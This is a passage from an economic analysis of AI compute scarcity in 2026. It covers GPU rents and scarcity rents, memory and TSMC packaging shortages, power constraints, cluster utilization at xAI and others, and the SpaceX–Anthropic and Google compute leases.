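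| Case | Investment per GPU | Share of time rented | Running costs per hour | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | $40,000 | 100% | $0.30 | $2.35 |
| Higher cost | $60,000 | 80% | $1.00 | $4.85 |
| Higher cost and a rapid fall in chip prices | $60,000 | 80% | $1.00 | $6.57 |

In the middle case, the scarcity rent is $1.77 an hour at SemiAnalysis' price and $4.07 at Ornn's. In the last case, it is almost zero at SemiAnalysis' price but still $2.35 at Ornn's. So the B200's spot price probably included a substantial scarcity rent, unless owners expected chip prices to collapse.

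Temple 8 argues the opposite, that rising memory prices will make a B200 more expensive to replace than it was to buy. An owner who expected that would have lower costs than in any case in the table, so the scarcity rent would be larger. Nvidia may also take some of that rent through the purchase price.

Prices on longer contracts seem to include much less scarcity rent. For the B300, Sarı found a median advertised price of $5.02 with a commitment and $9.32 on demand, though the two medians come from different groups of providers, so the true discount may be smaller. The committed price is close to the middle case for the B200, a cheaper chip. SemiAnalysis reports that neoclouds typically earn between 13% and 19% a year on four- to five-year lab deals, not far above the 10% return assumed in the table. A lab that reserved its chips early may therefore pay little more than the cost of supplying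 them, while the same chips would rent for far more on the spot market.

### Why rising rents for old chips matter

A rise in the rent for an old chip is better evidence of scarcity than a high rent for a new one. The chip hasn't improved and its owner paid for it years ago, so neither quality nor manufacturing cost can explain the increase. More expensive new servers can still push up the rent indirectly, because they lead customers to keep renting old chips for longer.

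A faster replacement would normally make an old chip cheaper, because customers compare what they get for their money. According to Temple 8, a B200 can generate about 12,305 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word) per second, and an H100 about 3,000. At Sarı's on-demand prices, a million tokens would cost about 18 cents on a B200 and 36 cents on an H100. If customers could get as many B200s as they wanted, few would rent an H100 for this work at that price.

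Part of the gap has other causes. Temple 8's speed for the B200 assumes a low-precision number format, which doesn't suit every task, and SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still offer the best value for training. But availability probably matters too. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings, compared with 30% of H100 listings. The status of other listings was often unknown, so these figures don't measure how many chips were sold out.

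Renewals are another sign. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. DoNews reported that by November, renewals of Hopper contracts (for H100s and H200s) cost twice the original rate. Doubling would raise an H100 contract signed at $2 in late 2024 to $4, close to the advertised on-demand rate, but would raise one signed at $3 in 2023 to $6, far above any H100 price in the table. The doubling therefore probably did not apply to the oldest H100 contracts.

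The shortage did not raise rents for every old chip. Sarı's median rent for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. These chips are apparently too slow or have too little memory to replace an H100, even when H100s are scarce.

### Are customers or researchers driving up rents?

The main objection to using GPU rental prices as evidence about research is that customers' use of AI may explain them, and there is good evidence that it contributes. SemiAnalysis attributes the 2026 surge mostly to people using AI, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Tunguz found that jumps in B200 prices tended to coincide with or follow the release of major new models, when customers rush to try them.

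A lab's customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Suppose a lab can earn $4 per GPU-hour by serving customers. It should run only the experiments that it values at more than $4 per GPU-hour. If rising demand lets it earn $9 instead, it should also drop experiments worth between $4 and $9. The value of another GPU-hour for research has then risen from $4 to $9, even though the lab's research ideas are no better, because more valuable experiments are now waiting. Each researcher also has fewer chips to work with, so hiring another adds less. Growth in customer demand can therefore make compute the binding input for research.

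The argument assumes that the lab moves chips to wherever they are worth most. If the lab instead reserves a fixed number for research, customers may face usage limits while experiments continue as before. Chips are also not perfectly interchangeable. SemiAnalysis finds that serving large models works best on Nvidia's newest systems, which link many GPUs closely. A shortage of these systems might have little effect on experiments that run well on H100s.

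Demand from customers is also hard to separate from demand from researchers, because inference includes work for a lab's own engineers, and this internal use has grown rapidly at OpenAI. So when Nvidia attributes higher rental prices to inference, the demand may come from research as well as sales.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose in 2026, while cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic made AI token prices plunge. Customers used much more AI, but their spending grew more slowly. The lead economist at Ramp, a business payments company, found that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

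If customers' payments alone supported rents, this slowdown should have eased the pressure on rental prices. It didn't, which suggests that labs' research, or investment ahead of future sales, also supports them. This evidence is weak because token use was still rising, and a lab in a price war may rent expensive chips to keep its customers even if it loses money.

### Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute

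Anthropic's purchases show that at least one frontier lab was short of compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's amended IPO filing (Form S-1) that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Rijo attributes the change to about $5 billion of short-term compute.

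That is less than 1% of the $895.4 billion in compute commitments that Rijo also reports. But those commitments include capacity for future years, which would have been little help if Anthropic needed chips immediately. Short-term capacity usually costs more. If Anthropic paid the premium Sarı found for the B300, it could have bought the same computing time for about $2.7 billion by committing earlier. The other $2.3 billion would be the cost of having reserved too little. In the spring, people at several labs had admitted to Albergotti that this might have happened. Anthropic may well have used different chips and paid a different premium.

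The purchase shows that Anthropic thought the extra compute was worth at least its high price when it signed. It doesn't show whether the company used the chips for research. Even if the chips served customers, they may have let researchers keep other chips they would otherwise have lost.

By the end of November, Anthropic's shortage of chips seemed to have eased. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic was returning chips and that SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity, had cut its hourly price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. If Anthropic had been paying $15.50, it now valued the marginal Blackwell chip at less than that. But even $11 was more than Ornn's price for a B200, so the cut may have corrected an unusually high price rather than reflected a glut.

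Anthropic may have returned chips because cheaper capacity from its long-term deals arrived, or because its needs changed when it postponed pretraining its next model. Either would have made expensive short-term chips less valuable to Anthropic, while other buyers were still paying more for a B200 than in September.

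## Which part of the compute supply is short?

High GPU rents show that working GPUs are scarce, but the shortage could arise at any point in the supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processor on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Other companies make the memory, and a packaging plant joins it to the processor. A server maker builds the result into a machine, which needs a building, a grid connection and electricity. In late 2025, some companies had chips but no powered buildings to put them in. During 2026, the strongest evidence of shortage was in memory and at TSMC.

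### How the shortage can move

The parts of the compute supply can hardly replace one another. A GPU without electricity does nothing, however much memory it has, so the example lab's fixed recipe describes chips and power better than it describes researchers and chips. In a teaching calculator from Stanford, the supply of compute therefore grows only as fast as its slowest-growing part. The default growth rates are 45% a year for chip production, 35% for networking, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, which makes energy the bottleneck. The calculator's makers describe it as a toy, not a forecasting model.

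The calculator's rule can give the wrong link if some links start with spare capacity. For example, a country might have chips for 60 units of compute and power for 100, with both growing at the calculator's rates.

| Year | Chips | Power | Usable compute | Short link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 60 | Chips |
| 1 | 87 | 115 | 87 | Chips |
| 2 | 126 | 132 | 126 | Chips |
| 3 | 183 | 152 | 152 | Power |

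Chips remain the bottleneck for two more years, even though their supply grows three times as fast as the supply of power. In the third year, chips for 31 units of compute have no power, and the growth of usable compute drops from 45% to 21%. GPU rents might not reveal the switch from a chip shortage to a power shortage, because working GPUs can be scarce both before and after it. The ability to charge extra passes from chipmakers to the owners of powered buildings.

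### Chips waiting for power

At the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that the company's main problem was a shortage of power and of finished buildings close to it, not of chips. Microsoft had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. Another chip is worth nothing to a company in that position until a building is ready. At the user cost of $18,000 a year from the earlier example, a chip that sits idle for six months costs its owner $9,000.

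Cloud companies gave TSMC a different account two months later, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). When its chairman, C.C. Wei, asked them about electricity, they said that they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. TSMC also looked into turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no problem.

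Both accounts can be right. Power is short at particular places and dates, so one company may lack buildings for its chips while another has room for more chips than it can get. The cloud companies also had a reason to play down the power shortage, since they wanted TSMC to build more factories.

Wei later gave power more weight. *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June he listed it among the bottlenecks, along with chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers. In July he said the company was checking the progress of AI data centres so that its chips would not end up in inventory (transcript, TSMC, 2026). By October, TSMC had sent teams to examine power supply and construction in the United States. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC still found more demand than it could supply after allowing for power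 and for its customers' finances. TSMC benefits from optimism about chips, but it was also spending $60–64 billion that year on the strength of this assessment.

Electricity prices are a poor guide to whether power limits compute. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in a future year. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $333.44 for the year beginning in June 2027, which was auctioned in December 2025. The later price was the maximum the rules allowed, and PJM still fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target, so the price understated the shortage.

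Yet this more than elevenfold increase adds less than 3 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour, if each GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, as SemiAnalysis' figures imply. Someone with an idle B200 that could rent for $6.62 an hour would pay many times the normal price of electricity to run it, but usually can't get a grid connection within the month at any price. A power shortage therefore delays projects much more than it raises their running costs.

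Electrical equipment causes some of the delay. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that large power transformers took about 128 weeks to arrive and cost 77% more than in 2019. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 83 gigawatts, roughly four years of output at the rate it planned to reach in 2026. These queues are consistent with what the cloud companies told Wei, because a company that ordered early already has its place in line. They matter most to a lab that decides late that it needs another site.

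### The memory shortage of 2026

The clearest price signal of 2026 was in memory. AI servers need DRAM (a computer's working memory), NAND flash for storage, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked right beside the processor. In the first quarter, SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two types of DRAM were on track to reach about four times (LPDDR5) and five times (DDR5) their level of a year earlier. Server makers then raised the price of AI servers by far more than their component costs had risen, so part of the profit from the shortage went to companies that made neither the memory nor the GPUs.

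DRAM contract prices kept rising, though more slowly. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives increases of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. Together these would triple the price in nine months.

The average buyer probably saw a smaller increase. According to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), the industry's DRAM revenue grew by 24.5% in the third quarter, to more than $192.6 billion. If the average price had risen by 40%, that revenue would mean makers shipped about 11% less memory. More likely, many buyers paid less than the going rate under older agreements. In the fourth quarter, price caps in long-term contracts covered nearly half of purchases. The market research firm TrendForce expected prices that quarter to rise by 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% with HBM included.

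Higher prices moved memory from phones and PCs to servers. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that memory makers kept shifting production towards servers, and that phone makers' allotments stayed tight even though they were building fewer phones. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) describes consumer electronics companies struggling to absorb the cost. AI companies could therefore get more memory by outbidding other industries, at least until memory makers had no more production to switch.

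As server CPUs (general-purpose processors) became easier to get, the strain on memory supply increased because cloud companies ordered more memory to go with them, partly for the ordinary servers that AI agents use. 蘇 adds that memory makers could not meet these orders because they lacked components, packaging and testing capacity, and flexibility in their factories.

Memory may soon take most of the money that cloud companies invest. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that their capital spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, while the share going to DRAM and NAND would rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory and $105 on everything else in 2026, then $202 and $95 in 2027. Spending on everything else would therefore fall by about 9% in 2027. Buyers would use less memory at such high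 prices if they could easily do without it, so the forecast implies that memory is a close complement to the rest of the server.

TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. Its quarterly forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to an increase of 8–31% during the year. It also forecasts a 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the newest type of HBM. At that price, the memory for a chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 would cost $6,900 to $12,700.

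### Queues at TSMC

The shortage at TSMC is easier to see in who gets capacity than in what they pay. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September TSMC was short of capacity for its two most advanced generations of chips and for CoWoS, the packaging that joins a processor to its HBM. Nvidia and Apple still received most of this capacity, while Amazon's cloud division had recently gained more for its own AI chips. An AI lab's access to compute may therefore depend on whether TSMC gives its supplier priority.

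TSMC's profits also suggest that it charges less than its customers would pay. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter, to 66.4%, and that the company expected it to fall slightly further in the fourth. New processes and foreign factories had raised its costs, so the margin is only an indirect measure of its prices. Still, someone who compared only price increases would conclude that memory is the input in short supply and overlook TSMC.

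Packaging was in especially short supply. Wei said in July that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. Companies rarely welcome competitors, so his remark is better evidence of a shortage than a general statement about strong demand. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that prices might eventually reflect the shortage.

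The size of the shortage is harder to establish than its existence. Wei joked that every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but that all the truths together are not the truth, so TSMC makes its own, lower estimate of demand. In October, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027, according to 박, but 郑 reports Wei saying that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. On 23 November, Digitimes' *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (2026) still described advanced capacity as short of demand. Its source was a TSMC executive who had good reason to sound optimistic at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to maintain confidence in the economy.

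Packaging could recover before wafers do. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months, though the monthly output in its title is a market rumour. A new factory takes longer. *台积电法说会* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) reports that TSMC's additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, announced in October, should start volume production only in the first half of 2028. A new generation of chips takes five to seven years from development to high-volume production. If packaging expands on schedule, some of the shortage may move back to wafers.

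### Splitting the price of a request

In principle, a price could identify the short link by itself. Pyltsov and Zeng (2026), in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, combine a model of the electricity grid with a model of data centres that answer requests to an AI system. Their model chooses which requests to serve, and where, so that the total value to customers minus the cost is as large as possible. Each limit in the model then has a shadow price. Leaving out small routing costs and the spare capacity that keeps waiting times short, the price of a request is:

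energy used × (local electricity price + shadow price of site power) + GPU time × shadow price of a GPU

Suppose job A takes one GPU-hour and one kilowatt-hour, and electricity normally costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. When capacity runs short, the least valuable job still running needs the same inputs as A, and its owner would pay $2.06 to run it. Job B takes the same GPU time as A but half the energy.

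| Situation | Electricity per kWh | Site power per kWh | GPU per hour | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | $0.06 | $0 | $0 | $0.06 | $0.03 |
| Too few GPUs | $0.06 | $0 | $2.00 | $2.06 | $2.03 |
| Site at its power limit | $0.06 | $2.00 | $0 | $2.06 | $1.03 |
| Congested power lines | $2.06 | $0 | $0 | $2.06 | $1.03 |

Job A costs $2.06 in all three shortages, so its price alone doesn't show which one is occurring. Job B's price distinguishes a GPU shortage from a power shortage, because B costs nearly as much as A when GPUs are short but half as much when power is short. If power is short, the local electricity price shows whether the grid is congested or the site has reached its own limit. Pyltsov and Zeng find a similar clue in the prices of input and output tokens, which use GPU time and energy in different proportions.

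One test of the method used a small model power grid with three data centres of 25 megawatts each, all running Llama-3.1-70B on H100s. In three separate six-hour scenarios, one site lost 60% of its GPUs, had its power cut to 10 megawatts, or could use only 30% of the usual capacity of its power lines. At the peak hour, the price of a million tokens of conversation rose from 0.7 cents to 40, 32 and 27 cents respectively. The local electricity price rose from about $57 to $2,413 per megawatt-hour when the lines were congested but stayed near $56 in the other two scenarios, so electricity prices alone would not have revealed the power cut.

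The simulation also shows how prices can hide the cause of a shortage. Conversation needs quick answers, so the affected site had to serve its own region, and the price there reflected the actual cause. Less urgent requests moved to the other two sites and filled their GPUs. The price of those requests then mostly reflected scarce GPUs, even when the original cause was congested power lines. Delayed grid connections in a few places could likewise raise GPU rents across the United States.

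To apply the formula to real data centres, an analyst would need:

- the number of working GPUs and the power limit at each site;
- the GPU time and energy that each kind of request uses, including cooling and idle chips;
- the number of requests from each region and how quickly they need answers;
- the capacity of power lines, the costs of power plants and other customers' demand for electricity;
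- what customers would pay rather than lose service.

Cloud companies hold most of the first three and grid operators hold most of the fourth, so the two would have to cooperate. The last is the hardest to find, and Pyltsov and Zeng constructed it from the range of posted prices and an assumed elasticity of demand.

The model's prices also omit the cost of buying GPUs and buildings, which is why a million tokens normally costs less than a cent in the model. A real price far above that level doesn't necessarily indicate scarcity. The model leaves out training and customers' ability to postpone work, both of which matter to a frontier lab.

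### When the limit is a law

A government can also restrict the supply of chips. US export controls bar companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers' prices give a rough idea of how much the controls limit supply there. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese distributors were asking 3 million to 3.5 million yuan for a rack of eight B200s, about 50% more than similar equipment cost in the United States.

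Anyone who paid that premium valued the chips at least that highly, even without the maker's normal support. But the premium depends on enforcement as well as demand. If smuggling is easy, competition between smugglers keeps the premium small, however much Chinese companies want the chips. If enforcement improves, the premium may rise without any change in what Chinese labs need. A fall could likewise come from looser rules, more smuggling or better Chinese chips.

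Controls can also raise compute prices in China while lowering them elsewhere. The 2026 US rules on remote access may have caused the small dip in on-demand rents outside China, but they would have made compute scarcer for the Chinese customers who lost access.

China's compute supply is probably limited by chips rather than power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger had only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same electricity. Cheap electricity partly makes up for the lower efficiency, but not for the shortage of chips. A new power line might put idle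 GPUs to work in the United States but add almost no computing capacity at a Chinese site that still lacks chips.

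## What does the use of existing clusters show?

Some labs get far more work out of their installed chips than others. In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk's lab xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs but was using only about 11% of their theoretical speed, while its rivals managed about 40%. In May, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic, which was struggling to serve its customers.

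### Three meanings of utilization

"Utilization" can refer to occupancy, busy time or model FLOP utilization (MFU). Occupancy is the share of chips that a customer has rented or a team has reserved. Busy time is the share of the time that those chips spend on useful jobs. MFU is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model needs. For a training run:

MFU = (tokens per second × calculations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak calculations per second per chip)

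Training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Suppose a lab trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 15,000 chips, each capable of 1,000 trillion calculations a second. Each token takes 3 trillion calculations. If the lab processes 2 million tokens a second, it uses 6 million trillion of the 15 million trillion calculations the chips could do each second, so its MFU is 40%. Much of the remaining capacity goes unused while chips wait for data from memory or other chips.

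Clusters with quite different problems can have the same overall figure.

| Cluster | Occupancy | Busy time | MFU while busy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few customers | 27.5% | 100% | 40% | 11% |
| Few jobs to run | 100% | 27.5% | 40% | 11% |
| Slow jobs | 100% | 100% | 11% | 11% |

More chips would not help any of these clusters much. One needs customers, another needs more experiments to run or more people to design them, and the third needs better software or a faster network.

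### Gaining 10,000 GPUs without buying any

Suppose a lab has 100,000 GPUs and its engineers raise MFU from 40% to 44%. The lab gets 10% more work from the same chips, as if it had added 10,000 GPUs at the old MFU. Renting those for a year at $2.35 an hour would cost about $206 million. The same money would pay about 100 engineers $2 million each. If the lab is short of compute and values a GPU-hour at $6, the improvement is worth $526 million a year.

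A lab that is short of chips therefore has a strong incentive to raise its MFU. If MFU stays low anyway, the lab may lack the engineers to raise it, or its hardware may limit MFU.

Reported utilization of large clusters is mostly around 40%. In The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, a researcher at one of xAI's rivals said that most competitors found it hard to exceed that level. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives a usual range of 35–45%, with Meta at 43% and Google at 46%, and says that xAI is aiming for 50%. These figures are undated and may not be comparable, because a lab's figure for one well-prepared training run will normally be higher than its average over all its chips, which includes small experiments and idle time.

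A high MFU also doesn't show that the work was worth doing. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a short summary of The Information's reporting, says that some xAI teams reran completed tests to report better figures. Rerunning a test raises busy time and may raise MFU, but it adds nothing to research.

### When low MFU is normal

MFU counts only arithmetic, but a job can also be limited by how fast a GPU moves data to and from its memory or exchanges data with other GPUs. When a model writes an answer one token at a time, it may use all the memory bandwidth while the arithmetic units sit almost idle. When it reads a long prompt, it may instead use all the arithmetic capacity and little of the memory bandwidth. A cluster that serves customers can therefore have a low MFU and still have no room for more requests.

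McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, measured these differences on a machine with eight B200s. They ran eight language models with various batch sizes and text lengths, and found that use of a single resource varied by up to a factor of 45 between workloads. A cloud company that bills by the hour charges the same rate for all of these workloads.

Their system, Agora, would charge for use instead. Every customer would pay 25% of the normal hourly rate for holding the machine. The rest of the bill would depend on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and traffic between GPUs. Average use of each would add another 25%. A customer who used twice the average memory bandwidth, half the average arithmetic and an average amount of traffic would pay 112.5% of the normal rate. Agora would cap the total at 150%.

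A cloud company could use Agora's records to see which part of its GPUs customers were using most, but Agora's prices would be a poor guide to scarcity. The formula divides each resource's share of the bill by its average use, so a resource that most customers barely use gets a high price per unit. A scarcity price would be close to zero for a resource that is plentiful. McDougall and colleagues don't expect frontier labs to gain much from such a system, because labs negotiate their own deals for large amounts of capacity.

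### Why utilization can move before price

On-demand providers rarely change their posted prices, partly because a price cut applies to every customer. Suppose a company has rented out 7,000 of its 10,000 GPUs at $3 an hour. If it cuts the price to $2.70, it needs to rent out another 778 GPUs to earn as much as before. Raising the price while it has idle chips could drive customers to a competitor. Some customers also prefer a predictable price to one that is better but uncertain, as McDougall and colleagues note.

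The table shows what might happen to this company as demand grows.

| Month | GPUs that customers want | GPUs rented | Occupancy | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 70% | $3.00 |
| 2 | 8,500 | 8,500 | 85% | $3.00 |
| 3 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 98% | $3.00 |
| 4 | 11,500 | 10,000 | 100% | $3.00 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | $3.60 |

Occupancy starts to rise three months before the price does. By month 4 the company is at full capacity, and occupancy is the same whether it is turning away 15 customers or 1,500. From then on, waiting lists and prices are more informative. In month 5, the higher price reduces demand to what the company can supply, so the queue disappears even though chips are no more plentiful.

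Only the cloud company knows its occupancy from hour to hour, so outsiders can seldom make full use of this early signal. They see the posted price and perhaps whether a chip is available.

High occupancy can also reflect hoarding. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand customers were refusing to give up their GPUs even after prices rose. Keeping 64 idle GPUs for two weeks at $2.35 an hour costs about $50,500. A startup might pay that to avoid waiting months to get GPUs again. Under Agora's pricing, the idle GPUs would cost only a quarter as much.

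Hoarding makes a shortage worse and can make it end abruptly. Once customers believe they can get chips when they need them, they have less reason to keep idle ones. Those chips return to the market, and rental prices may fall even if nobody has built a data centre or cancelled a project.

### Why xAI got so little from its GPUs

At 11% MFU, xAI's 500,000 GPUs did about as much work as 137,500 similar chips would at 40%. Even well-run clusters lose more than half of their theoretical speed, so Tom's Hardware was wrong to call the other 89% waste. It also applied the 11% to one data centre with about 220,000 chips, whereas The Information gave it for xAI as a whole.

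The chips sat idle partly because of how researchers work. The Information explains that training comes in bursts because researchers stop to analyse the results of one experiment before they decide on the next. More researchers, or AI systems that could do some of the analysis, would reduce the idle time.

xAI also had trouble making its chips work together. ypyl cites delays from limited bandwidth and slow connections when tens of thousands of GPUs had to synchronise. xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, also contained different generations of chips. If a fast chip finishes its part of a calculation in one second and a slow one takes two and a half, the fast chip sits idle for 60% of each step. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving slow chips less to do, but that takes time and skill.

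*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that slow connections and mismatched chips had also caused problems when xAI tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. More of the same chips would not have solved these problems.

Low utilization therefore doesn't identify the scarce input without further evidence, most of which only the lab has.

| Reason for low utilization | What the lab's records would show | What is short |
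|---|---|---|
| Researchers are still analysing results | Idle chips and no queue of experiments | Researchers |
| Chips wait for data from one another | Jobs run well on a few chips but slowly on many | Network capacity or engineers |
| Fast chips wait for slow ones | The newest chips idle during every step | Matching chips or engineers |
| The lab keeps chips free for busy hours | Full clusters by day and idle ones at night | Compute, but only at peak times |
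| Demand has fallen | Idle chips at all hours | Probably not compute |

Chips may also be idle for want of power, as some of Microsoft's were in late 2025.

### How labs ration compute

A lab that runs short of compute has to ration it. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was out of GPUs, and OpenAI initially offered its new model GPT-4.5 only to subscribers paying $200 a month. In March, he announced temporary limits on image generation because demand was overwhelming the company's GPUs.

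Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes serious capacity problems when Europeans and Americans were both at work. Anthropic responded by counting use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily towards subscribers' limits. This worked like a higher price at busy times and encouraged customers to move their work to hours when Anthropic had spare chips.

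Usage limits alone are weak evidence of scarcity. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so another request costs them nothing, and a lab would probably need some limits even if it had plenty of chips. A sudden tightening is stronger evidence, especially if it applies only at peak times, but it is better evidence of a shortage for inference than for research. If Anthropic's researchers could use the spare chips at night, they might have had enough compute for many experiments even while customers faced limits during the day.

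Outages are harder to interpret, because a software fault can stop a service that has plenty of chips. A queue of experiments would be much better evidence about research, but labs rarely reveal how long their researchers wait. One researcher did describe a backlog to Forethought, but it doesn't show how valuable the waiting experiments were, because even a long queue may contain mostly experiments that researchers would drop if they had to pay for the chips.

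### What Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX

The lease between SpaceX and Anthropic shows what one AI lab agreed to pay for compute that another was willing to give up. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, so the terms appear in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended filing for its stock market listing in June. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. The lease covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, along with processors, storage and networking.

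Under the amended lease, either company can give 90 days' notice to end it, but only after the first three months. News reports often describe the lease as having a 90-day exit, which matches the original filing that Willison (2026) quoted in May. Anthropic's full-price payments would total about $44 billion by May 2029, but after those three months each company was committed only to the next 90 days, for which Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion. The lease is therefore better evidence of how much Anthropic valued compute in 2026 than of what it expected to need in 2029.

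The earliest possible exit was in November, when Anthropic was reportedly returning chips, but those chips may have come from another contract.

The monthly fee comes to $5.27 per GPU-hour across 325,000 GPUs. Under a similar lease, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, according to *SpaceX*, in the newsletter robonomics. That is $11.46 per GPU-hour, more than twice as much.

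Different chips could explain most of the gap. robonomics estimates that about 95,000 of Anthropic's GPUs are at Colossus 2, the newer site, which would leave about 230,000 at Colossus 1. If Anthropic paid Google's rate for the GPUs at Colossus 2, those at Colossus 1 would cost $2.71 an hour each, close to what H100s were renting for. The filing doesn't split the fee this way, so the calculation shows only that the two leases could be consistent with each other and with market prices.

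### Did SpaceX have compute to spare?

SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for its own models as well as its obligations to Anthropic. Together with xAI's low MFU, this suggests that the chips it leased out were adding little to its research. Anthropic could also make better use of some of them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic used Colossus 1 for inference, where a small group of identical chips can answer a request without waiting for slower ones elsewhere in the data centre.

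The lease could have made sense for xAI even if it still had some use for the chips. Suppose both labs valued a completed calculation equally, and Anthropic achieved 40% MFU while xAI achieved 11%. A GPU-hour worth $5.27 to Anthropic would then be worth $1.45 to xAI, so both companies would gain from the lease. Inference often has a low MFU, however, so the real difference in value may have been smaller.

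SpaceX also had a financial motive, because it was about to sell shares to the public. Alderson suspects that the leases reflected SpaceX's wish to improve its accounts, as well as a real shortage of compute and the company's skill at building data centres. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue from its AI business rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. At the full rate, Anthropic's lease would account for about half of the third-quarter figure. Google may also have had mixed motives, since it reportedly owns about 6% of SpaceX.

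Even so, Anthropic and Google had little reason to pay such sums for chips they didn't need. The simplest explanation is that they were short of compute, while xAI was short of the engineering and network capacity to use what it had. Chips, data centres and power may be the main constraints on the AI industry, as SpaceX's filing says, but they don't seem to have been the main constraints on xAI that spring.

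### How renting out chips made them scarce at xAI

The leases also changed what compute was worth inside SpaceX. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, Musk was warning engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs. He had also sidelined some internal projects, including the image and video generator Grok Imagine, and warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities.

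At the rate Google pays, an experiment that uses 1,000 GPUs for a week costs SpaceX about $1.9 million in lost rent. When the chips would otherwise have been idle, the same experiment cost little more than the electricity. xAI's managers therefore had good reason to cancel experiments they would have approved a year earlier.

If utilization at xAI rose after these leases, it might only mean that SpaceX had rented out the idle chips, so it would be poor evidence that xAI's researchers had found better uses for compute. SpaceX has also kept building, with capital spending of $19.6 billion across the whole company in the third quarter. If it builds data centres mainly to rent them out, its spending is better evidence of its customers' need for compute than of xAI's.

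Estimates of a lab's compute based on ownership can be wrong for the same reason. They would count the 325,000 leased GPUs as xAI's, although Anthropic uses them.

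## What does the pay of top researchers show?

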